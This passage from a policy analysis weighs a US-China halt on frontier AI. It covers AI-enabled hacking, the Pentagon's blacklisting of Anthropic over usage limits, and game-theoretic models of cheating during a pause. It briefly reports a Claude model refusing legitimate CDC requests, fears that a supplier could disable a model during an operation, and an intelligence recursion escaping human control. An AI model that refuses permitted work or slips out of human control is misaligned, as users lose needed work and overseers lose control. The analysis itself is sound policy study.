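The best counterargument is that the United States and China have a common enemy in criminals who use AI. Chen wrote that the technology was making attacks far cheaper and easier to launch, which helps criminals as well as states. AsiaOne reported that 67 percent of 1,000 executives surveyed by IBM and Palo Alto Networks said AI attacks had targeted them within the past year. But Martin reported in mid-September that attacks had not yet grown in proportion to the record number of reported software flaws. The case for limits therefore rested more on attacks that criminals might soon launch than on past ones.

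Criminals who steal from banks and hospitals are a problem for any government, but Beijing also has other reasons to keep hacking under state control. FireEye found that the groups it tracked ranged from military units to contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and Xi's earlier reforms were partly an attempt to control them. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its operators appeared to be undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The Chinese government worked to control its military hackers, so it is unlikely to want students to have similar capabilities.

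This shared interest is a much stronger reason to limit access to AI models than to halt their development. Anyone can already download open models, and these would remain available if the training of new ones stopped. Governments can also repair their systems, and better models would help them do so. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that even limits on access could draw money and attention away from such repairs and concentrate power in a few companies and agencies.

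A halt would still limit how capable criminals' AI models eventually become, but that benefit would come later. Open models trail closed ones in hacking skill by only months, so even with a halt, criminals can expect to have something like today's strongest model next year. A government that agreed to a halt now would immediately start to forgo better tools for its own agencies.

The two countries would also disagree about how to limit access. As with safeguards against biological misuse, a strict rule would change little for American companies, which can close a user's account, but would force Chinese companies to stop publishing their models for download.

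### Limiting use and halting development

A limit on use determines who may have a capability. It can leave a government's own agencies free to use that capability and its companies free to build something stronger. Under the June order, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw two models but could continue to train their successors. But the order also barred the company's foreign employees from using either model, which may have slowed its research a little.

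Limits on use can even increase a capability's military value, because a model is worth more to the NSA if criminals and foreign governments lack it. This is one reason the US government could act against Fable 5 within two days of Amazon's warning, while its agencies were still seeking access to the same family of models. A halt on development would have required the government to go without a successor to Mythos and to trust that China was halting development too.

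The 2015 pledge also limited only how hacking was used. China kept its hackers and their tools, remained free to spy on the American government, and promised only not to hack for one purpose. Even so, compliance was partial and seems to have weakened within about three years. This is a discouraging precedent for a halt triggered by hacking ability, which would require both countries to give up improvements in the tools themselves.

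An agreement to keep the strongest hacking models away from criminals is more plausible, because each government could carry it out at home without weakening its own intelligence services. The protocol on nonstate actors that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in May points toward such an agreement. Intelligence interests would still influence the negotiations, however. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that the United States should keep talking to China about AI partly to understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

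## Military planning and intelligence: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On February 26, 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon said it wanted neither use, but it would not let a supplier forbid them. A halt agreement would also let outsiders limit a capability the military wants, so the dispute gives some idea of how Washington might react to such an agreement.

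### What planning and intelligence work involves

Armies collect far more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted messages than their analysts can examine. AI can translate and summarise this material, pick out a vehicle or a name, and connect reports about the same place. Targeting software compares what sensors have found with what commanders want to hit, then proposes a target and an aircraft or battery that could reach it. Staff officers compare possible plans by estimating the time, fuel and ammunition each one needs and how the enemy might respond. A language model can quickly draft many plans and look for weak points in each.

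US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Claude sorted and analysed intelligence in the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

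Claude may have been used in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic entered into the court record media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Neither Anthropic nor the government has explained what the model did. The military has also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran, with people making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

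### How much AI helps

The evidence that AI improves this work is thin. The best-known figure comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of a US Army corps that had adopted Maven. In exercises, about 20 people matched the efficiency of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure compares staff numbers and doesn't measure whether the targets were the right ones. It also covers all of Maven, so it doesn't show how much a language model adds. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, software drafted courses of action in seconds, while officers took about 15 minutes, but a general who described the results said that not all the software's plans would have worked.

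Officials' remarks about the newest models are weaker evidence. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to praise its replacements. Another official told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. But that official was comparing Claude with a government platform that could not run agents or connect to an inbox, and was not talking about planning a battle.

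None of this measures whether AI helps commanders make better decisions. Measuring that would require staffs to fight the same simulated campaign with and without AI. But governments can want a technology without such proof. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened to blacklist the company.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

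The government was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until late 2025. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

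On January 9, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

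Trump announced his ban in a social media post more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered every military contractor to stop doing any business with Anthropic, and made the formal designation on March 3. But the government still needed Anthropic's product. Both men gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using it, and on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

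### The reasons on each side

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy separate pieces of data about a person, and a model could assemble them into a detailed record of that person's life. "All lawful uses" would therefore permit some of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei said the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

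The government's argument is partly that voters elect a president to command the armed forces and did not elect Anthropic. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two bans would not have blocked anything the department wanted to do at the time. Officials may have worried more about the precedent, since a company that can forbid two uses could later forbid others.

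The other part of the argument is about reliability in war. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. No commander would want to depend on such a call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, although Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object to it. Models do sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access.

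Michael went further in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The California court found nothing to support this. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test. Anthropic cannot change the model afterwards or see what soldiers ask it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

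### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company under the older, narrower law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She reasoned that a government that feared sabotage would not have threatened to declare the company essential, kept negotiating with it, or later discussed working with it on its Mythos model. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

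In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one, under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions are no defence. Anthropic could not change a deployed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of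 Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deceit, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On the majority's reading, the next supplier to object would face the same choice between giving in and being officially designated a threat to national security. That reading seems too broad, because every developer shapes its models through training, and by that standard any of them could be a supply chain risk.

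On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling threatens all defense contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, and the designation stands until it acts. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

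### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Trump's ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three uses the company will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are the limits Anthropic had insisted on, but the published contract also permits "all lawful purposes" and states most of its limits in terms of existing law.

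| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws", including through purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other decisions | No separate limit | No high-stakes decisions where the same rules require human approval |
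| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, safety filters that OpenAI runs, and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

The limit on weapons is only as strong as the rules it refers to. The main one, a 2023 Pentagon directive, requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's standards even if the law changes. The published text only partly supports this, because it cites the directive by date but elsewhere refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. OpenAI relies more on running its models only in the cloud, because it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is a real obstacle, but a weapon with a good connection could in principle take instructions from a distant data centre.

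The limit on surveillance is clearer, at least since March 2, when the two sides added the words about deliberate tracking and purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still allow surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

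OpenAI also kept more practical control than Anthropic had. It can update its filters while the military is using the system, and says it can independently check whether anyone crosses its limits. Anthropic could do neither. If the Pentagon had mainly feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more. The difference between the two companies was that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's clause and Anthropic did not. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

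This is mildly encouraging for a halt agreement. The Pentagon will sign limits on its use of AI if it can present them as its own rules, and a treaty that the president signs and the Senate approves would meet that condition better than a company's terms of service. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. Washington would find it easy to accept a limit it could change by itself, but such a limit would give Beijing little reassurance.

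### Replacing Claude

Switching suppliers was fairly easy. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about two months later than planned because so many systems contained it. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Palantir sells such systems and was unlikely to say otherwise, but no one has published evidence of a serious disruption.

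The Pentagon could therefore punish Anthropic without giving up any capability for long, because three other suppliers were willing to sell. A halt on development would apply to all the suppliers at once, leaving the Pentagon with its existing models and no better ones to buy. Anthropic's ban on two uses that the Pentagon said it did not want led to threats, a blacklist and months in court. The Pentagon would probably fight much harder against an agreement that stopped progress in planning and intelligence altogether.

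This comparison is limited because Hegseth complained that a private company wanted a veto over the military, whereas a treaty would also bind a rival's forces. American governments have agreed with Moscow to limits that they would not have accepted from a missile manufacturer.

### What China wants from military AI

China's military has its own reasons to want help with planning. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and its official media have long complained that some officers cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or deal with the unexpected. Software that drafts and tests plans might make up for some of that inexperience.

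China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was moving towards "intelligent" forms, in which AI plays a central part, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told a Communist Party congress to speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China also urged the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. The two positions are compatible if China expects the United States to gain that advantage.

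Procurement records give a better idea of what the Chinese military buys. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) examined 343 AI contracts from 2020, including contracts for autonomous vehicles, surveillance, logistics, electronic warfare and command systems, and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI contracts from 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned defence companies were still the leading suppliers, but that private firms and universities had also become important. Both studies rely on public notices, so they miss secret purchases, and a contract does not show that a product works or that soldiers use it.

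Chinese claims about performance need the same caution. In 2025 Reuters described a system that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built on a DeepSeek model. The researchers, who were promoting their own system, said it could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take conventional planners 48 hours. Like the American figures, this measures speed, not the quality of the assessments. In a 2024 study of Chinese military journals, Bresnick found that many experts doubted their forces had the data and networks to make AI work well in war.

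No Chinese AI company is known to have refused its country's military as Anthropic did. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, so a company would have little ground to refuse. American companies can make a dispute public, which also lets Beijing see what the Pentagon wants. Washington has to infer Chinese intentions from contracts, speeches and journals, so it could overestimate Chinese progress and become less willing to agree to a halt.

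### Why strategic planning is an awkward trigger

A treaty that halted AI development when models became capable of strategic planning would have to define strategic planning. Running a company, negotiating a merger and conducting a lawsuit also involve long-term goals and opponents who react. A model that can reroute a retailer's lorries after a flood needs only different data to reroute an army's ammunition after an air raid. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other general-purpose models, not specialised planning machines, which suggests that planning ability comes with general ability. If so, general progress in AI would be enough to trigger the halt.

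Testing it would also be difficult. In the British and American hacking tests, the model either broke into the simulated network or did not. A campaign plan is harder to score because its quality depends on what the enemy does, and experienced officers often disagree about it. Testers could have models play war games, but a high score might show only that the model had learned the game. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of human players in an online league of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, but this did not show that it could conduct real diplomacy. More realistic tests would need real war plans and real estimates of enemy forces, which neither the United States nor China would show to inspectors.

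An auditor could instead measure how long a model can work towards a goal without help. That is easier to score, but it would be a poor measure of skill against an opponent, and ordinary commercial agents would meet the trigger as readily as military planning systems.

Violations would also be hard to detect. A military staff that plans with a forbidden model produces the same orders as one that plans without it, whereas new missile silos show up in satellite images and a cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's network. Even Anthropic, which supplied Claude, could not see how the Pentagon was using it, and inspectors from a rival state would have less access than Anthropic did.

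As with hacking, armies could still improve their planning during a halt on training by building better tools around existing models. The official who worked much faster at home complained about missing connections and tools, not about a weak model.

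## Automated AI research: the gain from cheating at the point of the halt

A model that is good at hacking or planning helps a state do those things, but automated AI research would speed up progress in both and in everything else frontier models do. A halt triggered by automated AI research would require two rivals to stop just when continuing in secret might benefit them most, because a cheater could turn a lead of a few months into a lasting one.

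### How a short lead could grow

AI progress has depended largely on a limited number of skilled researchers. If a model could do their job, a developer could run thousands of copies around the clock, and each improvement would make the copies better at finding the next one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this loop an "intelligence recursion" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. They think the loop could lead one country to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, and that the country could then dominate every rival.

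In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate roughly how much a fixed lead in time grows when measured in ability. The scenario starts when a model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed that takes 18 months, but the first half of the distance in ability takes about 15 months and the second half only three. Suppose a rival stays exactly six months behind throughout. At the start it trails by about 6 percent of the total distance. By Gan's formulas, it has covered less than a third of the distance when the leader finishes, so the gap in ability has grown about twelvefold.

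Such a lead would probably extend to many military uses at once. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) points out that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and other tasks together. If that continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will reach many first. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated research could also produce new weapons and hacking abilities faster than governments recognise them, which would delay their defences and any international response.

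Whether the lead would last is much less certain. RAND has argued that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding accidents and disruption. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years. But a government does not need proof of a lasting advantage to cheat, or to fear that its rival will. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner would gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage.

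Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a halt triggered by dangerous capabilities is implausible, because militaries want those capabilities and, without verification, neither side would trust the other to stop. Models of technology races can be used to examine how large the prize must be, and how slowly cheating must be detected, for that conclusion to follow.

### Racing models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is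 the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

The danger depends on how much a team can gain by being reckless. If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners, but if it is close to zero, recklessness decides the race and nobody takes any precautions.

More information can make the race more dangerous. For two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ at 2, the formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither knows anyone's skill, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that knows its rival is just behind is under pressure to take risks that it could avoid if it knew it was far ahead. More competitors usually increase the danger too. With five teams instead of two, the chance of disaster when no team knows anyone's skill rises from zero to 60 percent.

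That complicates a halt agreement, because inspectors would show each side how close the other was. But the model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck and find that openness usually helps. Rivals compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, and this outweighs the danger that close rivals will drop their precautions. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which even a small lead makes victory very likely. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager expect research to be more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one, as the next frontier model probably will. If automated research makes a small lead decisive, inspections could leave both countries in more danger should the agreement collapse.

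A lack of information also has dangers. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how close Germany was to building one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

A trailing country does not always take the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy dangerous technologies, and finds that the trailing country holds back until it catches up if the rivalry is moderate or its own abilities are weak. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) shows that the leader can sometimes secure this restraint by sharing other discoveries, much as the nuclear powers offer civilian technology to states that give up the bomb. But when the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is in a middle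 range. Automated research could raise the rewards and push the gap out of that range.

### The four payoffs in Gan's game

Gan's game adds costly monitoring and a limited time to react. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, can pause AI development together. Each then decides whether to keep its promise or advance in secret. Proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a five-year pause, prompted the paper.

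Each country places a value of 1 on surviving (Gan's Y) and a further 4 on strategic control (Gan's Z), meaning the power to shape what happens after the race. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and the other fails to respond, in which case the cheater takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. A country's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value it would then have, minus 0.8 if it develops AI or 0.2 if it pauses.

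| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation (C): both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Unanswered breakout (T): it advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race (R): both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting (S): it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets a higher payoff by advancing than by pausing, whether the other pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or advances (1.0 rather than 0.6). Without monitoring, both advance and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

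### The monitoring condition

Suppose inspectors and intelligence agencies discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the victim has a response window of w months. The chance that they discover the programme in time is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If they do, the victim restarts its own programme, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

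Gan derives the condition for an agreement in four steps.

1. A country keeps its promise if cheating pays no more on average than cooperating. That requires e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R. The left side is the chance of escaping discovery times what the cheater gains over a race, and the right side is what cooperation gains over a race.
2. With Gan's payoffs, T − R is 2.2 and C − R is 1.5. The chance of escaping discovery can therefore be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms, m must be at least 0.383/w.
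3. Monitoring costs each country 27m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month.
4. Both limits can hold only if 0.383/w is no more than 0.056, which means that w must be at least 6.9 months.

A country with less than 6.9 months to react would need so much monitoring that the agreement would no longer be worth having. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a more tempting weapon also requires closer monitoring. In Gan's model, the same monitoring is worth less when there is less time to act on what it finds.

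At the start the window is 12 months, and a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of going undiscovered, which few defence ministries would accept. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take about 0.19 discoveries a month by Gan's formula, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### Why the window shrinks

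Gan assumes that both countries keep building data centres during the pause, for customers and for safety research, and that their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. After two years, the leader's model has not improved, but a follower that begins to cheat has 16 times the computing power it had when the pause began, so its research runs four times as fast.

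The catch-up time falls by about half, not three quarters, because the follower also learns from the leader, and more compute does not speed up that learning. In the model, this learning closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. It slows as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy, which is also why the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader who was only six months ahead. If China relies as heavily on American advances, the United States would have more time than the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed. But Gan derived the 81 percent from the scenario's other assumptions rather than measuring it.

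| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0 to each country, so the agreement becomes worse for them than an open race between months 18 and 24. The catch-up time passes the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9. Nothing visible has happened by then, as both countries may have complied fully and the gap between their models is the same as on the first day.

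Other inputs move this date a long way.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
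| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never holds |

Parity in compute makes a breakout harder to deter, because the follower needs less time to catch up, though Zaidi and Dafoe thought parity might have helped the Baruch Plan. Gan calculates that if a follower has a quarter of the leader's compute and relies entirely on its own research, an agreement is possible only if it is at least 4.9 months behind. With equal compute, it would have to be at least 11.6 months behind. China has about a seventh of America's computing power and has trailed by seven months on average, so an agreement could at least begin. If Chinese chipmakers closed the hardware gap, the United States would have less time to answer a breakout.

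### What Gan assumes

The payoffs are invented for illustration. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and that the catastrophe risks and monitoring costs are also chosen inputs. The 18.9 months are therefore an example, not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The decline in the follower's catch-up time is more robust, because it occurs whenever the follower's research capacity keeps growing while neither model improves.

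Gan derives the follower's catch-up time but assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the last workable month can fall to 12.4.

Several of the game's simplifications favour an agreement. Every discovery is true and public, so there are no false alarms or arguments about ambiguous evidence. Monitoring costs only money, which leaves out the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors also see things that would help in a war. Other simplifications work against an agreement. The game covers only one round of decisions, whereas countries that expect to deal with each other for years have more reason to cooperate.

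The most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage, such as by disabling the leader's data centres.

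### A larger or smaller prize

The value of control, Z, is the game's closest equivalent to military value. The figures below vary only Z. They are original calculations from Gan's formulas, not results from the paper.

| Value of control (Z) | Cooperation (C) | Breakout (T) | Race (R) | Chance of discovery needed | Response window needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | None | None |
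| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% | 6.9 months |
| 8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 50% | 8.9 months |
| 16 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 60% | 7.4 months |

If control is worth twice as much as survival, a country gains nothing by cheating, and the countries can keep their promises without inspectors. If it is worth eight times as much, the window must be 8.9 months, and the agreement fails at about month 11 instead of month 18.9.

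When control is worth more than about 8 times as much as survival, the window needed becomes shorter again. A bigger prize makes cheating more tempting, but it also gives both countries more to lose in a race that ends in catastrophe, so they will pay for more monitoring. This assumes the price of monitoring stays the same, but a country that valued control 16 times as much as survival would probably hide its work more carefully and be more reluctant to let inspectors near it.

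When Z is between 2 and about 2.7, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The cheater gains slightly, and it knows that the victim does better to keep waiting than to start a dangerous race for a small gain.

### The reply that there is no prize

Many supporters of a halt believe the winner would gain nothing. If nobody can control the system that automated research produces, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is based on this fear. Hendrycks and colleagues partly share it, since they expect a fast intelligence recursion to escape human control by default.

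Gan's formulas can be used to calculate how high the risk of catastrophe must be to remove the temptation to cheat. In the main example, a lone breakout carries a 20 percent risk. With Z at 4, raising that risk to 34 percent lowers the payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as the payoff from cooperating. With Z at 8, the risk would have to reach about 43 percent. These figures, which are also original calculations, suggest that a government would have to believe it faced a substantial risk, though not certain disaster, to give up the prize.

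A secret breakout may be especially dangerous because the cheater would be rushing to finish before anyone noticed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a developer in a hurry spends less time at each level of capability, and so has less time to use its current models for safety research before it builds stronger ones.

Shared danger does not always discourage a race, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it does not affect each country's decision whether to continue. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever finishes first, and the rival will certainly continue. A country that stops still faces the 30 percent chance and also loses the race, so it might as well continue. The same would be true if the chance were 60 percent.

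This explains why neither country would stop alone, but it is a weaker argument against a joint halt. If stopping causes the rival to stop too, the danger falls for both and no longer cancels out. A joint halt again depends on whether each country can verify that the other has stopped.

Governments may also care more about their rival than about the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. A country that pauses alone always loses by this measure. The formula omits the shared danger, so much of that conclusion is assumed from the start. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts, more modestly, that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. They might then accept the 20 percent in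 Gan's example, and perhaps the 34 percent.

Another problem is that automated research may produce a military advantage before it produces uncontrollable systems. A country could hope to gain the advantage and then stop in time. The argument that superintelligence is worthless to its owner does not remove that hope. To remove it, nobody could be able to tell where to stop, and governments would have to believe this.

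Stronger fear of catastrophe does not always help an agreement in Gan's game either. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so the victim of a breakout would rather wait than join the race, and its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the agreement is no longer worth keeping. In a milder scenario, with a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 5.3.

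A model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests the opposite. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, two firms in the model race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The results probably differ because the models were built to answer different questions. A high risk can stop a country from wanting to race, but it also weakens any threat to race in response.

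### Deterrence by sabotage

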